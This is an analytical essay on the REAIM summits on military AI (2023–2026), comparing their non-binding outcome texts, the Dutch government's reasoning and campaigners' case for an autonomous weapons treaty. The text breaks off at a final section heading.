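# The REAIM summits on military AI and the campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty

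## What the three summits agreed, and the treaty talks that run beside them

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of intergovernmental summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The summits took place in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups take part as well as governments. Each summit ended with a short outcome document on the responsible use of military AI that states could endorse. Endorsing it declares political support but creates no legal duty.

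Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners for such a treaty argue that the REAIM summits distract governments from negotiating one. The hosts reply that the two efforts complement each other. Both sides cite the summit texts, which are short enough to compare clause by clause.

### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

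An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, such as a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever fits its target profile. States have not agreed on a legal definition, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) similarly describes systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention". A decision support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human who decides, such as a program that ranks suspected targets for an officer to approve. The difference between the two shrinks if the officer has only seconds to approve. Campaigners want a standard they call meaningful human control, which would set how far people must govern each use of force, but states have not agreed on what it would require.

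Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work, and in 2019 it produced 11 non-binding guiding principles. The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. By the time of the first REAIM summit, the group had made little progress towards a ban. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that this raised the question of whether to move the talks to a forum without the consensus rule, such as the UN General Assembly.

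In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group a new mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots. The mandate also told the group not to prejudge the nature of that instrument. States that wanted a treaty and states that wanted something weaker could therefore work on one draft, the "rolling text", and postpone the choice between the two. The Netherlands, which started REAIM, chaired the group during this work and so also led the drafting in Geneva. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described the group's task for its final year as producing a non-binding text that could open the way to negotiations. The group finished in September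 2026. Two months later the CCW's members adopted a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, according to a Swiss foreign ministry release quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. This fell short of the clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had sought.

### The three summits

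The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. They wanted to discuss military AI as a whole, which the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons did not do. About 2,000 people attended. According to Just Security, the summit had about 25 public panels and a closed meeting on the second day in which 80 states took part, many at ministerial level. Companies displayed their products in what the Dutch government called a "Responsible Innovation Hub".

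The summit's outcome document, the REAIM Call to Action, has 25 numbered paragraphs. Most of them record what the endorsers acknowledge about military AI, including that it may reduce harm to civilians, that nobody can fully anticipate its effects, and that soldiers who use it should understand its limits. In one paragraph, they acknowledge that states may suffer "a military disadvantage" if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it before enough testing. At the end, the endorsers invite states to develop national strategies and principles, train people and exchange good practice. They ask universities and think tanks for research and practical solutions, and they ask companies to promote responsible use and share their policies, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Just Security fairly described the result as "relatively unspecific regarding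 concrete measures and prudent in terms of commitment".

At the same meeting, the Dutch foreign minister announced a Global Commission of experts to study how militaries can develop and use AI responsibly. The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its 12 guidelines included having senior officials oversee high-consequence applications such as weapons. The declaration was more specific than the Call to Action, and neither document refers to the other.

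South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Attendance was again about 2,000, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The programme had grown to three plenary discussions and 47 breakout sessions, according to the ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Korean companies held an exhibition in the hotel lobby, partly to promote their products to visitors. In a speech published by the ministry, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul presented the new text as "our collective answer to the Call to Action".

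The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action has 20 paragraphs on the effect of AI on peace and security, the principles for responsible use, and future governance. The central part is a list of principles in paragraph 9, including that humans stay responsible for what AI applications do, that states build in safeguards against malfunction and bias, and that relevant personnel can understand and trace a system's outputs. Paragraph 12 contains an assurance that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with military research and innovation and does "not hamper" them. In The Hague the endorsers had invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join the Call, but in Seoul they invited only states to join the Blueprint and welcomed companies, academics and civil society to "support and associate with" it.

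Spain's foreign and defence ministries hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. More than 1,500 people registered and more than 80 delegations attended, according to the foreign ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). Before the summit, the ministry's *Summit 2026* stated that Spain aimed to turn principles that states had already agreed into "effective and tangible measures".

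The REAIM Pathways to Action reads more like a manual than its predecessors. It has seven introductory paragraphs, followed by 21 recommendations on law, national practice, international cooperation and relations with industry. A defence ministry that followed them would write testing requirements into its procurement rules and limit each system to the uses for which it had passed its tests. It would train operators before they used a system in the field, and keep audit trails and incident reports throughout the system's life. It might also appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The endorsers suggest that states build confidence voluntarily through exchanges of information on national policies and legal reviews, visits to facilities, table-top exercises, and lines of communication for a crisis. They also ask participants to anticipate advances that outpace the methods for checking AI systems,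 up to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, neither of which appears in the two earlier texts.

Some of this builds on the Blueprint, whose endorsers had already committed to further discussion of testing protocols and encouraged states to develop "effective legal review procedures". The 2026 summit went further by asking states to carry out the reviews and to put test protocols in contracts and doctrine.

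### Weapons, human control, nuclear arms and the treaty talks

The Call to Action does not contain the words "weapon" or "autonomous". The closest it comes is a reference to concern about escalation "within the spectrum of armed force", and nothing in it indicates that anyone at the Geneva talks had proposed restricting a weapon. The Blueprint does mention weapons. Paragraph 4 lists "high impact applications" that could deserve particular policy attention, starting with AI-enabled weapons, followed by decision support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint sets no limits on any of these uses.

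The Pathways is the only one of the three with a procedure for weapons as such. In paragraph 16, it requests that states conduct legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare "enabled by AI". In a legal review, a government checks before it fields a weapon whether its forces could use that weapon lawfully. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already conduct such reviews under Article 36. The Pathways refers to existing obligations and national procedures but adds no standard that an autonomous weapon would have to meet, so a state could fully comply with paragraph 16 and still approve a weapon that chooses its own targets.

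The wording on human control shifts from summit to summit. Endorsers of the Call undertake to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions", and they stress human oversight while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Responsibility differs from control, which concerns what a commander could decide or stop before the weapon fired. A court can hold a commander responsible after an attack on a target that the weapon picked by itself.

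The Blueprint is the only REAIM text that connects human control with the use of force. Under paragraph 9, appropriate human involvement includes measures that relate to "human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording is loose, since a measure need only "relate to" control and each state can judge for itself what is appropriate, but it is the closest that any REAIM text comes to the campaigners' standard. The Pathways call for decision support systems to assist human judgement and "not replace" it, but such software leaves the decision to a person in any case. The same paragraph makes the right level of human involvement depend on the operational context, the function, the system's technical characteristics, the operator's training and fatigue, and the balance of risks and benefits. These factors can justify close supervision of one weapon and very little of another. Spain's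 Ministry of Foreign Affairs used firmer language in the host country's own closing release, calling for "human responsibility and control at all times", above all in decisions on the use of force, but that phrase is not in the document that the other governments endorsed.

Of the three summits' documents, only Seoul's Blueprint addresses nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5, after a passage on keeping AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, the endorsers stress that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, this covers AI that analyses warnings of an attack as well as AI that might launch a weapon. The clause made headlines, as in The Manila Times' *Humans, not AI, should control nuke weapons* (2024). At least four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint.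 Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* lists the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan among its supporters.

The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. The omission is more striking because REAIM's own Global Commission had just proposed a stricter rule. Its September 2025 report recommended barring AI programs from ever authorising a nuclear strike, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from CIGI, a Canadian think tank on international governance. In paragraph 4 of the Pathways, the endorsers "take note" of that report and its recommendations but emphasise others: responsibility by design, risk-based governance, oversight and accountability. The Pathways expressly builds on the Blueprint and does not cancel it, but a government that endorsed only the 2026 text has not directly endorsed any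 statement about nuclear weapons.

The drafters in The Hague named no forum for treaty talks. Paragraph 19 of the Seoul Blueprint lists REAIM's own regional events and Global Commission, the American declaration, the CCW expert group, two other UN disarmament bodies and a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The endorsers stress that these initiatives "should be synergistic and complementary", and that the Blueprint is without prejudice to discussions elsewhere. This wording is the basis for the hosts' claim that the summits and the treaty talks support each other. It expresses a wish, and the endorsers set out no steps to achieve it, such as feeding REAIM's conclusions into the rolling text.

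The 2026 Pathways say less about the expert group than the earlier texts did. They "note" its ongoing work in a list with two General Assembly resolutions on military AI and a report by the UN Secretary-General. They describe REAIM as a platform for ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives for the promotion of responsible AI", a phrase that fits a declaration of principles better than a ban. None of the three texts calls for or opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons or negotiations on one.

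### Why the texts bind nobody

In a treaty, the parties agree that they "shall" do certain things, and provisions set out how a state joins, when its obligations begin and how it may withdraw. The REAIM texts have no such provisions and never use the word "shall". The main verbs in the Call are "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". Recognising a risk means accepting that it exists, and those invited to act can decline.

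The stronger words in the Blueprint add little obligation. "Must" occurs where the endorsers affirm that AI applications must comply with international law, which already binds states whether or not they endorse anything. The endorsers "commit" themselves three times, to further discussion and dialogue on measures for responsible AI, to cooperation on capacity-building, and to continued global and regional dialogue. These are promises to keep talking and to help others learn, and none of them prohibits a weapon.

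The recommendations in the Pathways are invitations, although opening verbs such as "uphold", "conduct" and "maintain" make them look like orders out of context. The end of paragraph 7 introduces them all with the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable". These stakeholders include companies, universities and civil society groups, which cannot take on a state's obligations under a weapons treaty. The more sensitive requests have further qualifications. States should share information on their policies "where consistent with national security", and build confidence "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate".

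The hosts have not claimed that these documents are legally binding. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Blueprint a "declarative document". The Dutch government, in *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*, describes endorsement of the Call as underlining the need to put responsible AI "higher on the political agenda" and to promote initiatives that help. The wording cannot show whether this kind of political support changes what armies do, which is a separate question from its legal force.

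### Who endorsed

| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 at the government roundtable | Over 60 announced; 57 in a later count | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | No invitation |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close; 45 on a later list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

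Sources disagree on how many states endorsed the outcome of the Hague summit. The first announcements said over 60, while Just Security, writing the following month, gave 57. Lee's Reuters report from the Seoul summit, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, rounded the figure to about 60. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the outcome. Austria, which supports a ban on autonomous weapons, did not endorse it either.

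*U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that 96 states attended the Seoul summit and 61 endorsed the Blueprint. That leaves 35 that did not, though news reports put the number that declined at about 30. China sent a delegation and joined the ministerial discussion but declined to support the Blueprint. The hosts excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

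China endorsed the 2023 Call, the first and vaguest of the three texts, but neither of the later ones. The United States endorsed the first two and dropped out at the third, at a time of strained relations with its European allies. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) covers both earlier summits in one sentence, in which around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a modest blueprint. That is true only of Seoul, since Just Security, DW and Lee all put China among the endorsers of the 2023 Call.

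Dawn also reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit signed its declaration, or about two in five, down from nearly two in three in Seoul. More governments signed after the summit. An undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, names 45 states, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Pakistan, Turkey, Ukraine and Austria, which had declined to endorse the Call three years earlier. India, Brazil, South Africa, the United States, China and Russia are still not on the list.

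## Why the hosts chose a non-binding summit open to all

The fullest account of the hosts' reasoning is in the Dutch parliamentary record, because ministers had to explain the first summit to a parliament that had requested something else.

### From binding rules to a summit on AI

On 24 April 2019, the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated American and Russian plans to leave the INF treaty on medium-range missiles. During the debate, eight members led by Sven Koopmans of the governing VVD proposed a motion on newer weapons. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) warned that technology was producing cheap, easily made weapons that could kill on an unprecedented scale. They argued that such weapons could count as weapons of mass destruction, yet existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They called on the government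 to work with like-minded countries, practically and realistically, as a driving force for a treaty or other binding international rules to control the production, deployment, spread and use of these weapons. They wanted the rules to go as far as possible and have the widest possible support. The house adopted the motion on 14 May with only one party against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag*, 2019).

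The motion does not name AI or autonomous weapons, but a few months later Koopmans described it as covering drones and killer robots. In their written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Koopmans and Blok (2019) differed on how dangerous these were. Stef Blok, the foreign minister, was reluctant to call them weapons of mass destruction and argued that autonomy could also reduce civilian casualties. But he rejected "fully autonomous" weapons in advance, a much narrower class than autonomous weapons in general. Under the definition he used, such a weapon carries out the whole targeting process itself, from setting the military goal to choosing the time and place of attack.

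In his first full response to the motion, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2019), Blok told parliament that the world did not need a new treaty because existing international law was sufficient for now, extra rules could hamper useful civilian technology, and new technologies were too diverse for one general treaty. A year later he still thought existing law sufficient, but announced in Rijksoverheid's *Opvolging motie Koopmans c.s. over beheersing van de productie, plaatsing, verspreiding* (2020) that legal experts would look for gaps. The experts concluded that the law was adequate for the time being, though it might need reinterpretation.

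The government came closest to the motion in March 2021, when Blok described its plans for that year in *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2021). He intended to hold an international conference and launch an arms control initiative there on one or a few technologies, such as drone swarms and robotics. The initiative would cover their design, production, export and use. One possible form he mentioned was a consultative draft of international regulation.

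By October 2021 the plans for the conference no longer included the drone swarms or the draft regulation. A new foreign minister, Ben Knapen, told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021) that the conference would focus on military AI. He called it a starting point and wanted countries to take a concrete step towards international agreements on norms, based on existing law.

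In July 2022 the aim became a joint international agenda, agreed with as many countries as possible. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra and Defence Minister Kajsa Ollongren added that they did not intend the conference to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and the ministers now stressed the need for modern armed forces and the benefits of AI to defence, as well as its risks. In January, three weeks before the summit, they wrote in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) that they wanted a final declaration and a first step towards an international agenda.

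From 2021 onwards, ministers presented the conference in each of these letters as a way of carrying out the Koopmans motion. After the summit, they reported in the June letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), that REAIM had done so. No minister announced that the government had given up on binding rules under the motion. Blok had doubted from the start that such rules were necessary, and the one plan that might have led to them appeared in one letter but not in the next.

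### The case for a broad and voluntary format

The ministers wanted a separate summit mainly because military AI extends far beyond autonomous weapons. In the January 2023 letter, they predicted that it would be decisive in data analysis, decision support, and intelligence and surveillance. Software for these tasks may determine whom an army attacks, yet it falls outside talks about weapons that attack on their own. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* for summit sessions left concerns about lethal autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and reserved the summit for the broader topic. This is a good reason to hold another meeting, but it does not explain why the result had to be voluntary, since states could also negotiate binding rules on decision support systems.

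The ministers thought companies had to take part because civilian firms develop most of the technology. Knapen wrote in 2021 that agreements should therefore include other actors as well as states. He also wanted a level playing field for Dutch firms, and his successors wanted to leave room for research and innovation. Governments also lacked expertise. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) told participants, "We politicians know the least about AI". Campaigners object to industry's role, but even if one accepts that role, needing companies' knowledge does not rule out a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention also deals with a largely civilian industry, and it binds governments, which then regulate their own companies.

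A modest text was also easier for rival powers to accept. Blok had warned in 2019 that competition between China, the EU and the United States made it hard to agree on norms for AI. Knapen argued that broader support would make agreements on military AI more effective. By that standard the Call to Action was a success, and in 2023 the ministers repeatedly pointed out that both the United States and China had joined it. However, it required almost nothing of them, and neither country endorsed the more detailed text in 2026.

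The ministers also held that countries needed a shared understanding before they could write rules. In the spring of 2023 states still lacked agreed definitions and disagreed about where partial autonomy became full autonomy and whether a ban was necessary. In the June letter the ministers called a broad dialogue essential for eventual effective international regulation. Hoekstra had gone further in his closing speech, saying that the summit's efforts "differ from traditional arms control" and that AI is "much more about risk management". Risk management means testing and supervising a technology that armies are going to use, whereas arms control can mean giving up a weapon. Hoekstra's description suits AI as a general technology better than a particular weapon, which states can define and prohibit.

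No minister specified how much understanding would be enough. Salima Belhaj, a member for the governing party D66, raised this problem in a committee debate on 5 October 2022, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). She told Hoekstra that the urgency had been obvious for years and that at some point the government had to stop doubting and choose. Because the CCW had produced no decisions, she wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel process with willing countries, and she saw the coming conference as the ideal moment. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party asked for autonomous weapons to be put on the conference agenda so that work on a treaty could begin there. Both cited earlier action on cluster munitions as a precedent, and Van Dijk also cited the treaty on landmines.

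Hoekstra answered that a ban makes sense only if nearly every country accepts it and others can verify that they comply. He compared autonomous weapons with nuclear ones. The Dutch government wanted a world without nuclear weapons, but he was almost certain that if NATO had had none, adversaries that did would have used the threat as blackmail. He regarded the CCW, however difficult, as the place where states would eventually have to agree. He promised to consider how the conference might touch on autonomous weapons, but warned that it would not come anywhere near solving the problem.

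Two of the four members present were more cautious than he was. Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat, would sign a treaty only together with NATO. Peter Valstar, from Koopmans's own party, would accept only rules that allies broadly supported and that verifiably bound possible adversaries. The near-unanimity of 2019 did not last once there was war in Ukraine and the question became more specific.

Hoekstra's argument is strongest where a country that gave up a weapon would be defenceless against a country that kept it. Ollongren gave the example of hypersonic missiles, which arrive too fast for a human to direct the defence. But Hoekstra's two positions together let any major power block a decision in Geneva under the consensus rule, and then prevent negotiations anywhere else by staying away.

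### Hammelburg's question and the ministers' reply

On 20 February 2023, four days after the first summit ended, another D66 member, Alexander Hammelburg, sent the ministers a list of questions. In *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), he asked why, given the urgency, the government had not sought an outcome in which participating countries committed politically to a ban on fully autonomous weapons and to strong regulation of AI in the defence industry.

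The ministers replied on 11 April that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach. They had wanted to put responsible military AI higher on the international agenda and improve understanding of it, and so eventually contribute to stronger regulation. They considered that goal amply achieved, given the attendance and the support for the Call. They added that the Call was compatible with Dutch efforts in the CCW, where the government sought to ban autonomous weapons that could not be used in line with international law and to regulate the rest. They saw little support for negotiations outside the CCW, to which all the major military powers belonged, and doubted that a treaty without those powers could be effective.

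That last point does not address Hammelburg's question, which was about a political commitment at the summit. Such a commitment would have required no new treaty and bound nobody. The argument about breadth does apply, though the ministers did not state its obvious conclusion, that the United States and China would probably have refused to endorse a text containing a ban. The ban the ministers supported was also limited, because international law already forbids a state to use a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. Most new restrictions would therefore have to come from regulating the other weapons.

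In the same reply, the ministers counted REAIM among their efforts to reach international agreements on autonomous weapons. Yet in the June letter they wrote that REAIM was broader than the mandate of the CCW expert group and offered no alternative platform for formal consultation or decisions on these weapons. These statements can both be true if the summit helps indirectly, for example by giving diplomats a better understanding of the technology to take back to Geneva, but the ministers did not explain how this would work. Their June statement protected the Geneva talks from a rival forum, and it also confirmed that REAIM should not be expected to produce a decision on autonomous weapons.

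REAIM met part of the motion's request. Koopmans and his colleagues had asked the government only to press for rules, with wide support and a realistic approach, and a first text with such broad support could reasonably count as a step in that direction. But the motion was about binding control of weapons, and the Call is not binding and does not mention any weapon. The ministers could point to the CCW for that part, though the Netherlands had been discussing autonomous weapons internationally since 2013, six years before the motion, and its commitment to seek a ban followed the advice of two official advisory bodies. Dutch policy as a whole therefore comes closer to the motion than REAIM does, but the ministers credited REAIM with carrying out the motion.

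### The Global Commission and its report

The Global Commission on REAIM was meant to continue the discussion after the first summit. In June 2023 the ministers told parliament that it would prepare strategic advice on frameworks and regulation for military AI. The commission describes its task more modestly, as promoting mutual awareness and understanding among the groups that work on the subject and offering recommendations to states, militaries and industry. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, who had long campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. The commission published its report on 24 September 2025, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), an event page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

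GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) mainly argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. For example, a team designing targeting software would decide at the outset what an operator must be able to understand and override, and would test for it, rather than leave the matter to a legal check before purchase. The commissioners set out three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law. Structured design and testing must ensure that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Institutions must give the people involved the training and support to exercise informed judgement.

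Five core recommendations follow:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, with enough detail to mark out unlawful uses.
2. Agree "at a legally binding level" that humans keep control of the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
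4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society. It could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting and later move into the UN system.
5. Create a central network of experts to help states that lack knowledge or capacity.

Only the nuclear recommendation calls for binding law, and the commissioners weaken it in their explanation by accepting "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can usually withdraw a policy declaration when it likes. None of the five recommendations proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. The first could affect these weapons, since a state that identifies unlawful uses of AI might include attacks that no human can adequately supervise, but it does not require states to include them. In their introduction, the commissioners complain that international initiatives have often concentrated on civilian AI or autonomous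 weapons and so neglected the wider strategic effects of military AI. The ministers had made the same argument for breadth, and it now had the support of some people who had wanted a ban.

The commission's work also tested the claim that dialogue leads to regulation. It produced one proposal for a binding rule, which the governments in A Coruña did not adopt. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds only two of the five core recommendations in the Pathways to Action, those on law and ethics and on national policies. RSIS attributes the omission of the nuclear recommendation to the nuclear-armed states' dislike of any conditions on their arsenals, and the omission of the permanent dialogue and the expert network to the cost of running new bodies. The governments had had only four months to consider the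 report, but the dialogue and the network would have given REAIM a permanent structure.

### The defence in A Coruña

By the third summit, the Dutch defended REAIM as a process with results. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026), the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called it "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". He traced its progress from the Call to the Blueprint and then to the UN General Assembly's first resolutions on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored. His figures made the growth in support look larger than it was, because he gave the number of endorsements for The Hague, over 50, but the number of participants for Seoul, over 90, many of which had not endorsed the text.

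Brekelmans began with Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025. By his account, 117 drones trained with AI to recognise strategic bombers navigated autonomously, identified their targets and struck. The example suited the hosts, because a broad ban on weapons that find their own targets might have denied such drones to a country defending itself against invasion. He also called it "unacceptable" to entrust machines with life-or-death decisions without proper human control. His remedies were trust, shared doctrine and a network of experts, and he warned that regulation "must be practical" because AI has civilian as well as military uses, "perspectives differ, and geopolitics matter". He mentioned neither a treaty nor the Geneva talks, whereas in 2023 his predecessors had at least described dialogue as a route to effective international regulation.

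Brekelmans told Reuters, in comments published by Dawn, that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while adversaries went ahead. In the standard version, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. A voluntary text does little to change these incentives, since a state that endorses it remains free to build whatever its rivals build. A treaty could change them, but only if the rivals joined and others could check their compliance, the two conditions Hoekstra gave in 2022.

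## Why campaigners call the summits a distraction from a treaty

Campaigners think a treaty can go ahead before every rival is ready to join. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped found Stop Killer Robots in 2013, made this case to the Dutch government before the first REAIM summit. Its paper *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* argued that states with high standards should go first if consensus produced no treaty or a weak one. This had worked for landmines and cluster munitions, where other countries often joined later. If the CCW talks failed, PAX wanted the Netherlands to launch another process with like-minded states. The Netherlands instead launched the REAIM summit, which produced the Call to Action rather than a treaty.

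The charge that the summits are a distraction combines several claims. Diplomats have limited time for autonomous weapons. A forum for voluntary texts lets governments that oppose a treaty look active. The word "responsible" implies that armies will adopt the technology and that only how they use it is open to debate. Companies that exhibit at the summits profit from adoption. While governments talk, armies already use AI to find targets. Critics made these claims in separate statements between 2023 and 2026, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

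### Three texts in February 2023

Much of the early criticism concerned the Political Declaration that the United States launched at the Hague summit, not REAIM's own Call to Action. The declaration turned Pentagon policy into voluntary guidelines for any country, covering everything from weapons to payroll software.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration's revised text of November 2023 with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Endorsing states undertake, among other things, to test systems throughout their service lives and to train users not to trust a machine's output blindly. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit how it built a system, so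 other governments would have to rely on that state's account.

The revision cut the declaration's measures from twelve to ten. The February version included human control over nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), but none of the ten later measures mentions nuclear weapons. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024.

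Stop Killer Robots attacked the declaration much more fiercely than the Call to Action. Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’* quotes Ousman Noor, the campaign's government relations manager, calling the declaration "toxic" and "an attempt to radically undermine global effort" towards a treaty. He did not make that accusation against the Call. The campaign's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) objected that the declaration did not ban weapons that target people or weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and that it set no limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area or with how much force. The United States and five allies had recognised in an earlier proposal in Geneva that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons, and the campaign considered the declaration a retreat from that position.

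In the same statement, the campaign said less about the Call. It described both texts as "vague and incoherent" and complained that releasing them at the closing ceremony had prevented participants from engaging with either. It also accused both of working against the momentum towards a treaty, so REAIM faced a milder version of the charge from the start.

A week later, on 23–24 February, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons that produced the Belén Communiqué. In it, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states (32 by the ICRC's count) agreed to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty that would both prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. Like the other two texts, the Communiqué is not binding, and it sets no timetable, but unlike them, it calls for a treaty. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* points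 out that it also brought in Caribbean states that do not take part in the CCW.

Mary Wareham compared the three texts in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, delivered to the CCW expert group in March 2023. She called the Communiqué "significantly stronger than its counterparts". She objected that the Dutch and American texts accept the continued development and purchase of autonomous weapons as long as these comply with existing law, processes and ethical principles, and she feared that both texts could encourage more investment in such weapons. Wareham and her colleague Bonnie Docherty repeated the comparison under the heading "Competing Statements" in *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

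The comparison suits the American declaration better than the Call. The declaration expressly covers weapons, whereas the Call never mentions them, so the Call's endorsers accepted autonomous weapons only by not objecting to them. Human Rights Watch treated all three as statements on one topic, but the hosts insisted that REAIM had a different topic.

### Limited attention

Before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots warned in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that states "should not get distracted" by initiatives that avoid the real consequences of military AI. It wanted them to concentrate on the coming session of the UN General Assembly, where a majority could vote to start treaty negotiations even if a small minority objected.

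The diplomatic calendar is crowded. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 the talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York, the UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on that subject. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a "patchwork of existing initiatives". A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of it, who cannot prepare for a summit and draft treaty language in the same week. But the campaigners name no delegation that neglected the treaty talks because of REAIM.

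Some governments managed to take part in both efforts. The Netherlands sent observers to the meeting in Costa Rica a week after its own summit. Austria, one of the treaty's main supporters, agreed in March 2024 to help chair the working groups on the American declaration and hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons the following month.

Campaigners object to meetings that do not aim at new law, not to extra meetings in general. In a statement to the UN in New York, Stop Killer Robots (2025) praised the Austrian conference and several regional ones for building momentum and widening participation beyond the usual arms control bodies. It did not mention the REAIM summits, though their hosts claim similar benefits for them. The campaign's complaint about REAIM therefore depends heavily on what governments use the summits for.

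### A way to look active

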